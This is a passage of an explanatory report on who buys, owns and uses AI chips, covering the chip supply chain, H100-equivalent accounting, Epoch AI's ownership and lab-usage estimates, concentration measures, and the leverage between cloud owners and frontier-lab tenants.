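# Who buys and holds AI chips: private acquisition and the concentration of computing power

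## What AI chips are and how they reach a buyer

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of artificial intelligence (AI) models. Developers train these models, and then run them for users, on many thousands of chips working together. The computing capacity of a set of chips is called compute. Five American technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) own most of the world's AI compute, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI. Some of the best-known developers, among them OpenAI and Anthropic, own very few chips and rent nearly all the compute they use. Leaders at most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Because supply is short, who gets the chips affects which companies can build the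 most capable systems, how much competition those companies face, and how much leverage a government gains by restricting exports.

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. To process text, a computer multiplies arrays of these weights by arrays that represent the text. Most of the multiplications do not depend on one another's results, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do many of them at once, while an ordinary processor does far fewer at a time. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes two main designs in *How AI Chips Are Made*. Graphics processing units (GPUs), such as those of the market leader Nvidia, developed from chips for drawing computer graphics and can still do other kinds of parallel work. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are more specialised, with circuits laid out for the operations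 that AI models use most.

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on an estimated 10,000 Nvidia chips, and GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly on 25,000 of a later type. IAPS also mentions a planned OpenAI and Oracle supercomputer with 400,000 chips. One chip would take about 2,000 years to do the work that 25,000 chips of the same type do in a month. Using more chips accounts for roughly 40 per cent of the growth in training compute, training for longer accounts for about 33 per cent, and using faster chips accounts for the remaining 27 per cent. Serving the finished models also takes a lot of compute. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its capacity for research and training and about half to serve around a billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

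### From design to data centre

Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in late 2022, illustrates how a chip reaches a buyer. Nvidia's engineers set the requirements, wrote an abstract model of the circuit's logic, and then used design software to turn that model into a physical layout. They designed the layout for one manufacturing process, using the factory's specifications. This work takes a year or longer for a leading chip.

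Nvidia sends the design files to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which manufactures the chip. TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, most of them in Taiwan. It builds up the circuit in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, and etch away the material that the pattern leaves bare, repeating the process over hundreds of steps. The most advanced lithography machines, which project the pattern, come from a single firm, ASML in the Netherlands. After fabrication, a saw cuts the wafer into separate processors, or dies, and testing screens out the defective ones.

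The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it, hold the model's weights and exchange data with it very fast. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM, which is the most expensive component of an AI chip. TSMC joins the memory and processor in a step called advanced packaging. Its version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), puts the H100's processor and six stacks of memory in one package, with wiring beneath to carry data between them.

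Wafers, packaging and memory have all been in tight supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components. In its estimates, Epoch AI assumes that a chip uses its share of a wafer about 12 weeks before it is sold, and its packaging and memory about eight weeks before.

Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro then mount the packages on boards and build them into servers, which commonly hold eight H100s each. Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100, mostly ships in racks of 72 chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales figures cites analysts' estimates of $2.6 million to $3.5 million for the first version of that rack. At those prices, 100,000 chips cost $3.6 billion to $4.9 billion, excluding the building, cooling and power supply. Epoch AI estimates that a Blackwell B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, a small part of the $30,000 to $40,000 price that Nvidia's chief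 executive, Jensen Huang, quoted in March 2024.

Nvidia records a sale when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, which may be a server maker rather than the company that will run them. The servers must then be assembled and delivered, and installing them in a data centre can add weeks or months. Getting enough electricity can cause further delay. One chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and a data centre typically draws about twice the combined rating of its chips because servers, networks and cooling also need power. A gigawatt, the unit companies often use when announcing projects, would therefore support roughly half a million chips.

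### Designers and buyers

The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and, because its chips are faster than most, over 66 per cent of the computing capacity. Nvidia sells to anyone who can pay, subject to export rules. AMD, its nearest rival in chips for general sale, does the same but sells far fewer.

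Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres. Google sets the architecture of the TPU, while Broadcom, an American chip company, does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders with TSMC, so in practice Google buys its own chips from Broadcom. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Google pays $12,000 for a seventh-generation TPU, well under half the price of a B200, which has a similar rated speed. That gap largely explains why a company would develop a custom chip despite the extra work. Amazon develops its Trainium series largely in-house through Annapurna Labs, a chip designer it acquired, and also uses the outside designers Marvell and Alchip. Each Trainium2 costs Amazon around $4,000.

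Custom chips are now a large business. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65 per cent more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The company has also begun shipping its first chip for OpenAI, CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported in September.

In China, Huawei designs the Ascend series and Cambricon designs the smaller Siyuan line. US export controls have cut Huawei off from TSMC. Both companies depend on a largely separate manufacturing chain that includes the Chinese foundry SMIC, which makes Cambricon's chips.

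The largest buyers are the hyperscalers, the five American companies that own the biggest fleets of data centres. They mainly use chips to rent out through the cloud, to supply their own AI laboratories, and to run products such as search and advertising. Meta is the only one without a cloud division. Epoch AI cannot say which use takes the most chips. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are younger companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, sometimes to hyperscalers. Microsoft, for example, rents capacity from neoclouds and then rents it to its own customers.

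Frontier labs, which develop the most capable models, have mostly rented their chips, but that has started to change. In December 2025, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, disclosed that Anthropic had ordered $10 billion worth of Google's TPUs (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Other businesses buy on a smaller scale. Apple, for example, reportedly paid up to $4 million for each rack of an upgraded Blackwell model. Governments also buy chips, chiefly for research and defence. The US government's El Capitan supercomputer holds about 44,500 AMD chips, which is large for a public-sector machine but would be a small order for a hyperscaler.

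### Counting unlike chips

A bare count of chips misleads, because one model may do ten times the work of another. Analysts therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents (H100e). As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines the unit, one takes the peak number of 8-bit operations per second that a chip can perform, divides it by the H100's figure, and multiplies by the number of chips:

H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ H100's peak 8-bit speed)

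Google's seventh-generation TPU, the TPUv7, performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Amazon said in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in place, but each has about two-thirds of the H100's rated speed, so together they count as roughly 920,000 H100e. Cambricon's main chip counts as about a quarter of an H100.

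Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. It chose 8-bit numbers because leading developers now widely use them to train and run models. Epoch calls the result an "imperfect proxy" because the speeds come from specification sheets. The largest omission is memory. Nvidia's H200 has essentially the same processor as the H100, so both score one H100e. But the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and moves 4.8 terabytes of data a second, compared with 3.35, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*.

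For some work, speed depends on how fast a chip can read its memory. To produce each new fragment of text, a chip must read the model's weights from memory. If the weights fill 70 gigabytes, an H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read them once, so it can give a single user at most about 48 fragments a second. An H200 could give about 69 because it reads memory faster, although it does arithmetic at the same speed.

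The H100e also leaves out networking. When a model is too large for one chip, several chips have to exchange intermediate results, and a slow connection leaves them idle. The performance model in *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) therefore includes the delay in synchronising chips, along with computing speed, memory bandwidth and memory capacity, whereas the H100e covers only computing speed.

How much this matters depends on the job. Training usually keeps the arithmetic units busy, and Epoch AI considers its conversions most accurate for that work. The conversions are much rougher for running models as agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. Epoch AI introduced an index in November 2026 that accounts for memory and communication between chips. It shows the world's capacity for running agents growing 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Ranking companies by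 H100e is therefore a fair guide to which could train a large model, but a weaker guide to which could serve the most users.

### Owning, using and controlling

The company that owns AI chips is often not the one that uses them. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre, and Anthropic as its user. Epoch AI's ownership figures count rented chips as the cloud company's, so a lab can train leading models on hundreds of thousands of chips and hardly appear in the figures. Ownership can also be divided, as with Meta's planned Hyperion data centre, which outside investors will partly own. A company that owns its chips outright may still have pledged them to a lender as collateral.

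Control is the power to decide who may run what on the chips, and several parties can hold it at once. A cloud company can decline to renew a contract, but the tenant decides what to run until the contract ends. A lender may gain some control if the borrower defaults, and a government may have some from the start through the conditions of an export licence. Epoch AI says it aims to describe which companies control the world's AI compute, and it assigns ownership without strict legal or financial criteria. Its ownership figures therefore only approximate control. The approximation is best for chips that a company both owns and uses, and worse where a long lease lets somebody else make day-to-day decisions.

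A company can also rank differently by stock than by sales. The stock is all the compute in existence, and sales are what chip designers add to it in a given period. Epoch AI estimates sales in 2025 at more than 10 million H100e and the cumulative total at about 20 million, so more than half of all the compute ever sold was sold in that year. (The number of chips is also about 20 million, because many weak chips and fewer strong ones average out to about one H100 each.) With such fast growth, a company that buys heavily for a single year can move far up the ranking, and one that pauses drops quickly. The cumulative figure does not subtract retired chips, but this matters little while most of the stock is so new.

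### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the top-five share, the percentage of the total that the five largest holders have. It does not show how evenly their holdings are divided among the five. The top-five share is 100 per cent if five companies hold 20 per cent each, and also if one holds 80 per cent and the other four hold 5 per cent each.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) distinguishes the two cases. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares, so large holders count disproportionately. Shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent give 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. The five equal companies score 2,000, the lopsided group 6,500, and a single monopolist 10,000, the maximum. Under *Guideline 1* of the US Department of Justice's 2023 merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a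 study of supply-chain chokepoints, divides 10,000 by the HHI to find the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 2.6 for a score of 3,800.

Both measures depend on what one counts. Nvidia accounts for about 50 per cent of chips sold, which would add 2,500 points to an index of designers, but about 66 per cent of computing capacity, which would add nearly 4,400. Small holders are a separate problem, because Epoch AI has to put a significant minority of the world's compute in a category called "Other". A category with 20 per cent would add 400 points if counted as one company, but only 20 points if counted as twenty companies with 1 per cent each.

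A high concentration score does not prove that anyone has market power. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers, and that the score means little unless it describes a real market, where buyers cannot easily turn elsewhere. The world's stock of AI chips does not fit that description neatly, since Google and Meta keep many of their chips for their own products rather than renting them out.

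## Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, the latest quarter for which it gives a final figure, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. Google owns the most, with around 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of those come from its own TPUs (range 3.1 million to 4.5 million). The other four have so far got most of their compute from Nvidia. Meta owns about 2.3 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Given a world stock of 20 million H100e, that leaves about 7 million between Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle.

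The next-largest owners have far less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave held about 850,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and that xAI, now called SpaceXAI, held about 550,000. Chinese companies together held just over 5 per cent of the world total, not counting smuggled chips.

A newsletter from Epoch AI gives the five hyperscalers a smaller share, about two-thirds. Most of the difference is probably due to Epoch AI counting Oracle's Nvidia chips twice until 15 April 2026, once under Oracle and again under "Other", which added around 1 million H100e to the world total. If the five companies held 14.2 million H100e, their share would be 71 per cent of a 20-million total but 68 per cent of a 21-million one. The correction also raised their early-2024 share from about 60 per cent to 63, so the upward trend changed little.

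The five companies own around 60 per cent of all Nvidia compute, which is lower than their overall share because it leaves out Google's and Amazon's custom chips. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States, regardless of who owns it.

### How Epoch AI estimates ownership

Hardly any company publishes a count of its chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer sold and then divides them among the buyers. Custom chips are easy to assign, since every Trainium goes to Amazon and, up to the end of 2025, every TPU went to Google. Most of the work is in assigning Nvidia's chips, because Nvidia supplies most of the world's compute and has many customers.

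Nvidia does not publish what each hyperscaler buys, but it often gives their combined share of its data-centre revenue when it reports earnings. In the quarter ending July 2024, cloud service providers accounted for roughly 45 per cent. For the first three quarters it reported in 2025, "large cloud service providers" made up about half. In the quarter ending January 2026, Nvidia changed the label to "hyperscalers", which made up slightly over half.

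The change of label matters because the two terms may cover different companies. Epoch AI takes "large cloud service providers" to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and "hyperscalers" to mean those four plus Meta. Nvidia's finance chief supported the second reading by telling analysts that the figure covered the top five. If both readings are right, the five companies bought closer to 60 per cent for much of 2025, and their share then fell as other customers' purchases grew faster. Epoch AI also assumes that Nvidia traces its chips through server makers to the final buyer. Nvidia's annual filing describes making such estimates from purchase orders and product specifications.

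Epoch AI uses two outside estimates to split the combined share among the companies. Bloomberg analysts estimated each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue up to January 2025. The research firm Omdia estimated how many Nvidia AI chips each company bought in 2024. The two agree fairly well. In both estimates, Microsoft bought about twice as much as Meta, the next largest buyer.

| Company | Share of Nvidia's total revenue (Bloomberg) | Nvidia chips bought in 2024 (Omdia) | Share of data-centre revenue, 2024 (Epoch AI) | Share of data-centre revenue, 2025 (Epoch AI) |
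|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 11% | about 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 8% | about 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 8% | about 9% |
| Oracle | no estimate | 125,000 | about 5% | 7–8% |

Bloomberg's percentages are shares of Nvidia's total revenue, which includes products such as graphics cards for gamers that hyperscalers presumably do not buy. Epoch AI converts them to shares of data-centre revenue, which was about 88 per cent of the total in 2024. Microsoft's 19 per cent of total revenue becomes 19 ÷ 0.88, or about 21.6 per cent, of data-centre revenue, which Epoch AI enters as 21. For the other companies, Epoch AI averages the two sources before dividing. Meta's 9.5 per cent becomes 11, and 7 per cent each for Amazon and Google becomes 8.

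A share of revenue is still not quite a share of chips, because large buyers pay less. Epoch AI cites the research firm SemiAnalysis for a discount of 5 to 10 per cent compared with what neoclouds pay. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and receive a discount *d*, each of their dollars buys more chips than the average dollar by this factor:

(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

If half the market gets a 10 per cent discount, the factor is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so Microsoft's 21 per cent of revenue would buy about 22 per cent of the chips.

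The analysts' estimates stop in January 2025, and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024. Epoch AI therefore checks whether the old shares still fit the companies' capital expenditure, the money they spend on buildings and equipment. The check works best for Microsoft and Meta, which run mainly on Nvidia chips. If Meta's share had stayed at 11 per cent, Nvidia hardware would have made up a smaller proportion of Meta's capital expenditure in 2025 than in 2024. That seems unlikely, because AI was driving the expenditure up that year. With a share of 13 or 14 per cent, the proportion grows slightly, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share.

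The adjustment is a matter of judgement. Epoch AI also sketched a model that works directly from capital expenditure, which gives about 11 per cent for Meta and 18 per cent for Microsoft. This check supports the rough size of both shares better than the last two percentage points. In a rare direct statement in January 2024, Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) that year. That would be about 12.5 per cent of those Nvidia sold, which also fits, though Meta never confirmed that it had bought them.

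Capital expenditure is a weaker guide to Nvidia purchases by Google, which also builds data centres for its TPUs, and Amazon, which also builds warehouses. For these two, Epoch AI relies partly on press reports that each had ordered at least $10 billion of Nvidia's Blackwell racks by January 2025. An order of that size equals about 5 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that year and covers only one product line. Some of the orders were delayed or cancelled when the first racks overheated, so the reports can't establish either company's share, though they make a collapse in it unlikely.

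The evidence for Oracle is the weakest of the five. Its capital expenditure was about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, roughly half of Meta's, but more of the money goes into computers because Oracle leases its buildings. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle accounted for 7 to 8 per cent of Nvidia's sales, which implies that it bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. By September, about 250,000 H100e were installed at Abilene, Texas, where Oracle supplies OpenAI. That would be about half of Oracle's new chips, a plausible share for its biggest project.

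Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation to measure the uncertainty in its estimates. To estimate Microsoft's holding, for example, the program repeatedly picks random values for uncertain quantities, such as the number of chips Nvidia sold and Microsoft's share of them, and calculates the holding from those values. The median result is the published estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles mark the ends of a 90 per cent range. Inputs vary more where the evidence is weak. Meta's share of AMD's chips, which rests on a single Omdia estimate of about 50 per cent for 2024, varies from 30 to 60 per cent in the simulation.

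Two companies' ranges can overlap even when their order is fairly certain. Epoch AI points out in its notes for users that the errors move together, because if Nvidia sold more chips than expected, all its customers hold more. The ranges cover only the uncertainties included in the model, so the true figure could lie outside them if Epoch AI has misread what Nvidia means by "hyperscalers".

CoreWeave's fleet can be estimated differently because the company is publicly listed and does little besides rent out chips. It disclosed 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. It had added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts that year, or about 1,470 watts per chip, including the rest of the server. For 2025 it disclosed only power, which reached 850 megawatts. Epoch AI converted the increase into chips using the mix of models Nvidia was selling, with a delay for installation. It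 estimated that CoreWeave had about 780,000 H100e in operation, or 850,000 including chips still waiting for power. At typical rental prices, the estimated fleet would have earned $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. None of the hyperscaler estimates has such a close check.

### Where the ownership figures are weakest

Subtracting the hyperscalers, CoreWeave, xAI and China from the total leaves about 17 per cent of the world's compute, or more than 3 million H100e, with no named owner. Neoclouds, of which there are dozens, may own most of it. Tesla said it had 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025. Research laboratories own some, and so do the projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", which governments sponsor but companies mostly own. None of these owners has nearly as much compute as a hyperscaler, so the unnamed group has little effect on the top-five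 share. But because the owners are unnamed, the data don't show how concentrated the rest of the market is.

Delivery lags affect comparisons between companies. For hyperscalers, Epoch AI counts chips once Nvidia has booked the sale, when some are still at a server maker or in a warehouse. For xAI, it mostly counts chips in working data centres. This makes hyperscalers look somewhat larger relative to xAI than they would if both were counted the same way. Nvidia's own stock of unsold and undelivered hardware, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, is not counted under any owner. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from an investment firm, separates chips into deployed, installing and announced, which deals with the timing problem, but only for Nvidia chips.

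Joint ownership is harder to handle. Outside investors own part of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee, yet Epoch AI assigns all of its chips to xAI for simplicity. At Abilene, Oracle buys the chips, while the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own all or part of the site. Assigning the chips to one company is a defensible way to show who controls them, but it can be quite wrong about who loses money if they stand idle. Epoch AI advises against using the figures for financial analysis.

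New disclosures can also change the estimates substantially. In March 2026 Epoch AI cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, after Amazon published its own figures. At two-thirds of an H100 each, the chips removed from the count were equivalent to over 700,000 H100e, nearly as much computing power as CoreWeave has. Epoch AI also leaves out the custom chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, because the volumes are small, and this makes its estimates too low. Counting data centres one by one would give an independent check, but by September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered only 86 sites, with an estimated 44 per cent of global AI compute.

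The 71 per cent figure could easily be off by a few points, but only a far larger error would change the general picture. For the five companies to own only half of the world's compute, there would have to be another 8 million H100e owned by others, more than twice the amount now listed without a named owner.

### How much compute the frontier labs use

Counting AI chips by user instead of by owner gives very different results for frontier labs. Epoch AI published its first such count in September 2026, covering the chips that five labs used for research, training and serving their models at the end of 2025.

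| Lab | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main source of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's fleet |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's fleet |
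| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX's fleet |

A million H100e is enough for dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none of the compute listed in their rows.

The medians for the five labs add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 31 per cent of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. This somewhat understates the labs' share, because their figures cover only chips in operation, while the sales total includes chips not yet installed. If chips take a quarter to install, about 16 million H100e were running at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the five labs used 38 per cent of them. If installation takes two quarters, only 12 million were running, and the labs' share rises to 51 per cent. But Google and Meta would then also have had fewer working chips to give their labs, which reduces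 the five labs' total to about 5.6 million H100e, or 47 per cent. The labs' share was therefore probably below half, though not by a wide margin if installation is slow.

The remaining compute has many uses. Google and Meta use large models to select the posts and advertisements people see. Other compute goes to smaller AI companies, openly available models, and work on images, biology and robotics. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of these uses.

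#### How the estimates for the labs work

OpenAI has disclosed that it had 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To estimate compute from power, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix of models Nvidia sold. For example, if Nvidia sold a million H100s that draw 1,500 watts each, servers included, and a million older A100s that draw 1,000 watts, the H100s would account for 60 per cent of the power. Epoch AI would then count 100 new megawatts at OpenAI as 60 megawatts of H100s and 40 of A100s, and divide each by the watts per chip to get the number of chips. It allows a 10 per cent chance that OpenAI's figures include cooling and other building loads, in which case OpenAI has fewer chips than this method estimates.

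A second method uses spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025. Epoch AI estimated the rate of spending at the end of the year and divided it by rental prices per chip-hour to get 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million from the power figures.

The main source for Anthropic is an internal OpenAI memo, written for investors, which put Anthropic's power at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making its rival look small, and Epoch AI widened the range of its estimate to allow for error. Epoch estimates that about half of Anthropic's power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It estimates an average of 865 H100e per megawatt across the whole fleet, which gives 1.19 million H100e for 1,377 megawatts. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which it built for Anthropic, alone held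 about 470,000 H100e, so a total above a million is easy to believe. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, only 42 per cent of OpenAI's, while its power was about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and a late surge in capacity could account for the gap.

DeepMind's range is the widest because Google does not say how much compute the lab gets. Google owned about 5 million H100e, with perhaps 3.4 million running. Its finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning compute served Google Cloud. That half includes business customers' use of Gemini, DeepMind's own model, so some of it counts as DeepMind's. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the internal half, or 46 per cent overall, which is 1.58 million H100e. These shares are too uncertain to establish whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute.

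The estimate for Meta's lab has the same weakness. Meta had about 1.7 million H100e running, and Epoch AI's central guess is that the lab had just over half, with the rest used to recommend posts and advertisements. The lab's share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to four-fifths. SpaceXAI's chips are much easier to count because SpaceX's filings describe its two big data centres. But the documentation gives 635,000 H100e, while the launch announcement gave 615,000, because it is unclear how many new chips were already working on New Year's Eve.

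Cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own platforms, and it is debatable whose compute that is. Epoch AI counts the chips towards a lab's total if the lab pays for them. It therefore includes the chips that serve Anthropic's models this way, which Anthropic pays for. It excludes the chips that Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models, because OpenAI did not pay for them, although including them could add up to about 25 per cent to OpenAI's total. OpenAI's lead or deficit against other labs therefore depends partly on this accounting choice.

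#### Changes during 2026

All of these figures are a year old, and the market changes quickly. Epoch AI found that the compute sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, designers would sell over 25 million H100e in 2026, more than the entire stock at the start of that year.

The two largest independent labs have been growing faster still. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put the company's 2026 compute bill at $50 billion in testimony, about three times what it spent in 2025. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which two labs that together have 20 per cent of the world's compute quadruple their holdings every year while the world total triples. Their combined share would grow by a third each year, double in about two and a half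 years and pass 80 per cent in five.

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's available compute by 2028, according to *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. He expects the two labs to take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, when newer chips will do three to five times as much work per watt. The direction of his forecast is well supported, but the date depends on both labs continuing to raise or earn enough money to outbid everyone else.

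### Renting from cloud companies and from rivals

SemiAnalysis says large rental contracts typically run for five years, and Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI keeps chips for several years once it has rented them. CoreWeave signed contracts worth $22 billion with OpenAI in 2025. Renters also contribute indirectly to chip designers' revenue. Nvidia told its shareholders that one "AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, had brought in a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers.

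A company that owns a huge fleet of chips may also rent capacity. In late 2025 Meta agreed to pay CoreWeave $14.2 billion for capacity through 2031. It had also signed a six-year, $10 billion deal with Google, and it agreed to pay the neocloud Nebius $3 billion over five years. Little of this capacity seems to have been running at the end of 2025. In early 2026 Meta was probably paying CoreWeave no more than a third of the full yearly rate.

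SpaceX, by contrast, rents chips to its competitors. In May 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, which has over 220,000 Nvidia chips (about 280,000 H100e). Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, more than twice its entire cloud bill for 2025. Google agreed to rent 110,000 SpaceX chips for $920 million a month starting in October, and the start-up Reflection AI signed a deal for $150 million a month.

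The Google deal costs about $11.50 per chip-hour if the chips run around the clock. In an August 2025 survey, SemiAnalysis found that a comparable Blackwell chip rented for $3.30 an hour on a three-year contract. Part of the gap may reflect a shorter commitment or services included in the price, and rental prices generally rose about 30 per cent in early 2026. Even so, a company with Google's resources was apparently willing to pay a very large premium for chips that already had power and a building.

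These leases leave SpaceX's own lab, SpaceXAI, with less computing power. The company's two main sites held around 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, and Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million after Anthropic began renting capacity. Google's lease would reduce that to roughly 800,000 unless SpaceX added more chips. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, so SpaceX may be renting out only what its lab cannot yet use.

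### Labs that buy their own chips

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to acquire hardware more directly. Until 2025, anyone who wanted to use a TPU had to rent it from Google. SemiAnalysis reported that year that Google would begin selling whole systems to outside customers, and that Anthropic wanted at least a million TPUs. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic placed orders worth $21 billion with Broadcom for seventh-generation TPUs, according to Epoch AI.

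Broadcom's target for Anthropic in 2026 is one gigawatt of TPU-based compute. Epoch AI calculates that this is roughly 600,000 seventh-generation TPUs, at about 1,700 watts per chip including servers. They would provide about 1.4 million H100e, more than the total compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects the deal to take 10 to 20 per cent of the year's TPU production. In April Broadcom agreed to give Anthropic access to another five gigawatts from 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

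OpenAI is developing its own chip with Broadcom. The two companies are contractually committed to deploying 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, as part of a plan for 10 gigawatts by 2029. OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.9 gigawatts.

The labs may not own these chips in the ordinary sense. CRN reported that Broadcom has brought in the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to help finance more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, and that it closed a first tranche of $35 billion in June for Anthropic's gigawatt. Epoch AI calls the ownership of a data centre apparently tied to the Anthropic order "complicated". A lab that leases chips from a group of investors avoids depending on a cloud company that builds competing models, but it still has to make its payments and find somebody to supply the building and the power.

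### What an owner can do to a tenant

A cloud company has the most power over a lab when the lab wants more compute. An existing contract protects the lab from rising prices, but any extra chips come at the current price, if the owner will rent them out at all. Labs that triple or quadruple their compute every year are always in that position, since most of what they will need next year is not yet under contract. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX all have their own AI labs and can give new chips to those labs first. They can hold a rival back without breaking its existing contract by declining to sign a new one.

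Owners have an incentive not to do this too often. Google's decision to devote about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business, at a time when DeepMind could surely have used more, suggests that a company can put rental income ahead of its own use of the chips. SpaceX's leases suggest the same. But both owners could choose differently when their current contracts run out.

A cloud company has more control over its chips when it serves a lab's models on its own platform. The lab may then have no operational control over the chips, so it cannot switch them to research to train something new. It also gives up part of the income. Anthropic reportedly gives the cloud company about half of its gross margin on such sales, which came to $360 million in 2025, or 8 per cent of its revenue. OpenAI used to receive 20 per cent of the revenue when Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models,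 but it has received none since a renegotiation in April 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Chip owners can also depend on the companies that use their chips. One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 72 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. OpenAI is Oracle's largest cloud customer. Anthropic may have been using around 58 per cent of Amazon's Trainium2 capacity at the end of 2025, and it is by far the largest outside customer for those chips. Amazon would have trouble finding another customer of that size for a chip that few others have learned to use, so it has reason to be cautious about raising Anthropic's prices.

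Labs have also spread their business across several suppliers. OpenAI now has agreements with Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and SpaceX. It runs its models on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, so it can move work between suppliers more easily than a lab whose software is written for one type of chip. Using several suppliers improves a lab's bargaining position only to the extent that others have spare chips, and most of the alternatives belong to the same five companies. At the end of 2025 CoreWeave and SpaceX, the two largest identified owners outside that group and China, had about 1.4 million H100e between them, while OpenAI and Anthropic were using 2.9 million.

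## How chip designers reserve scarce components and factory capacity

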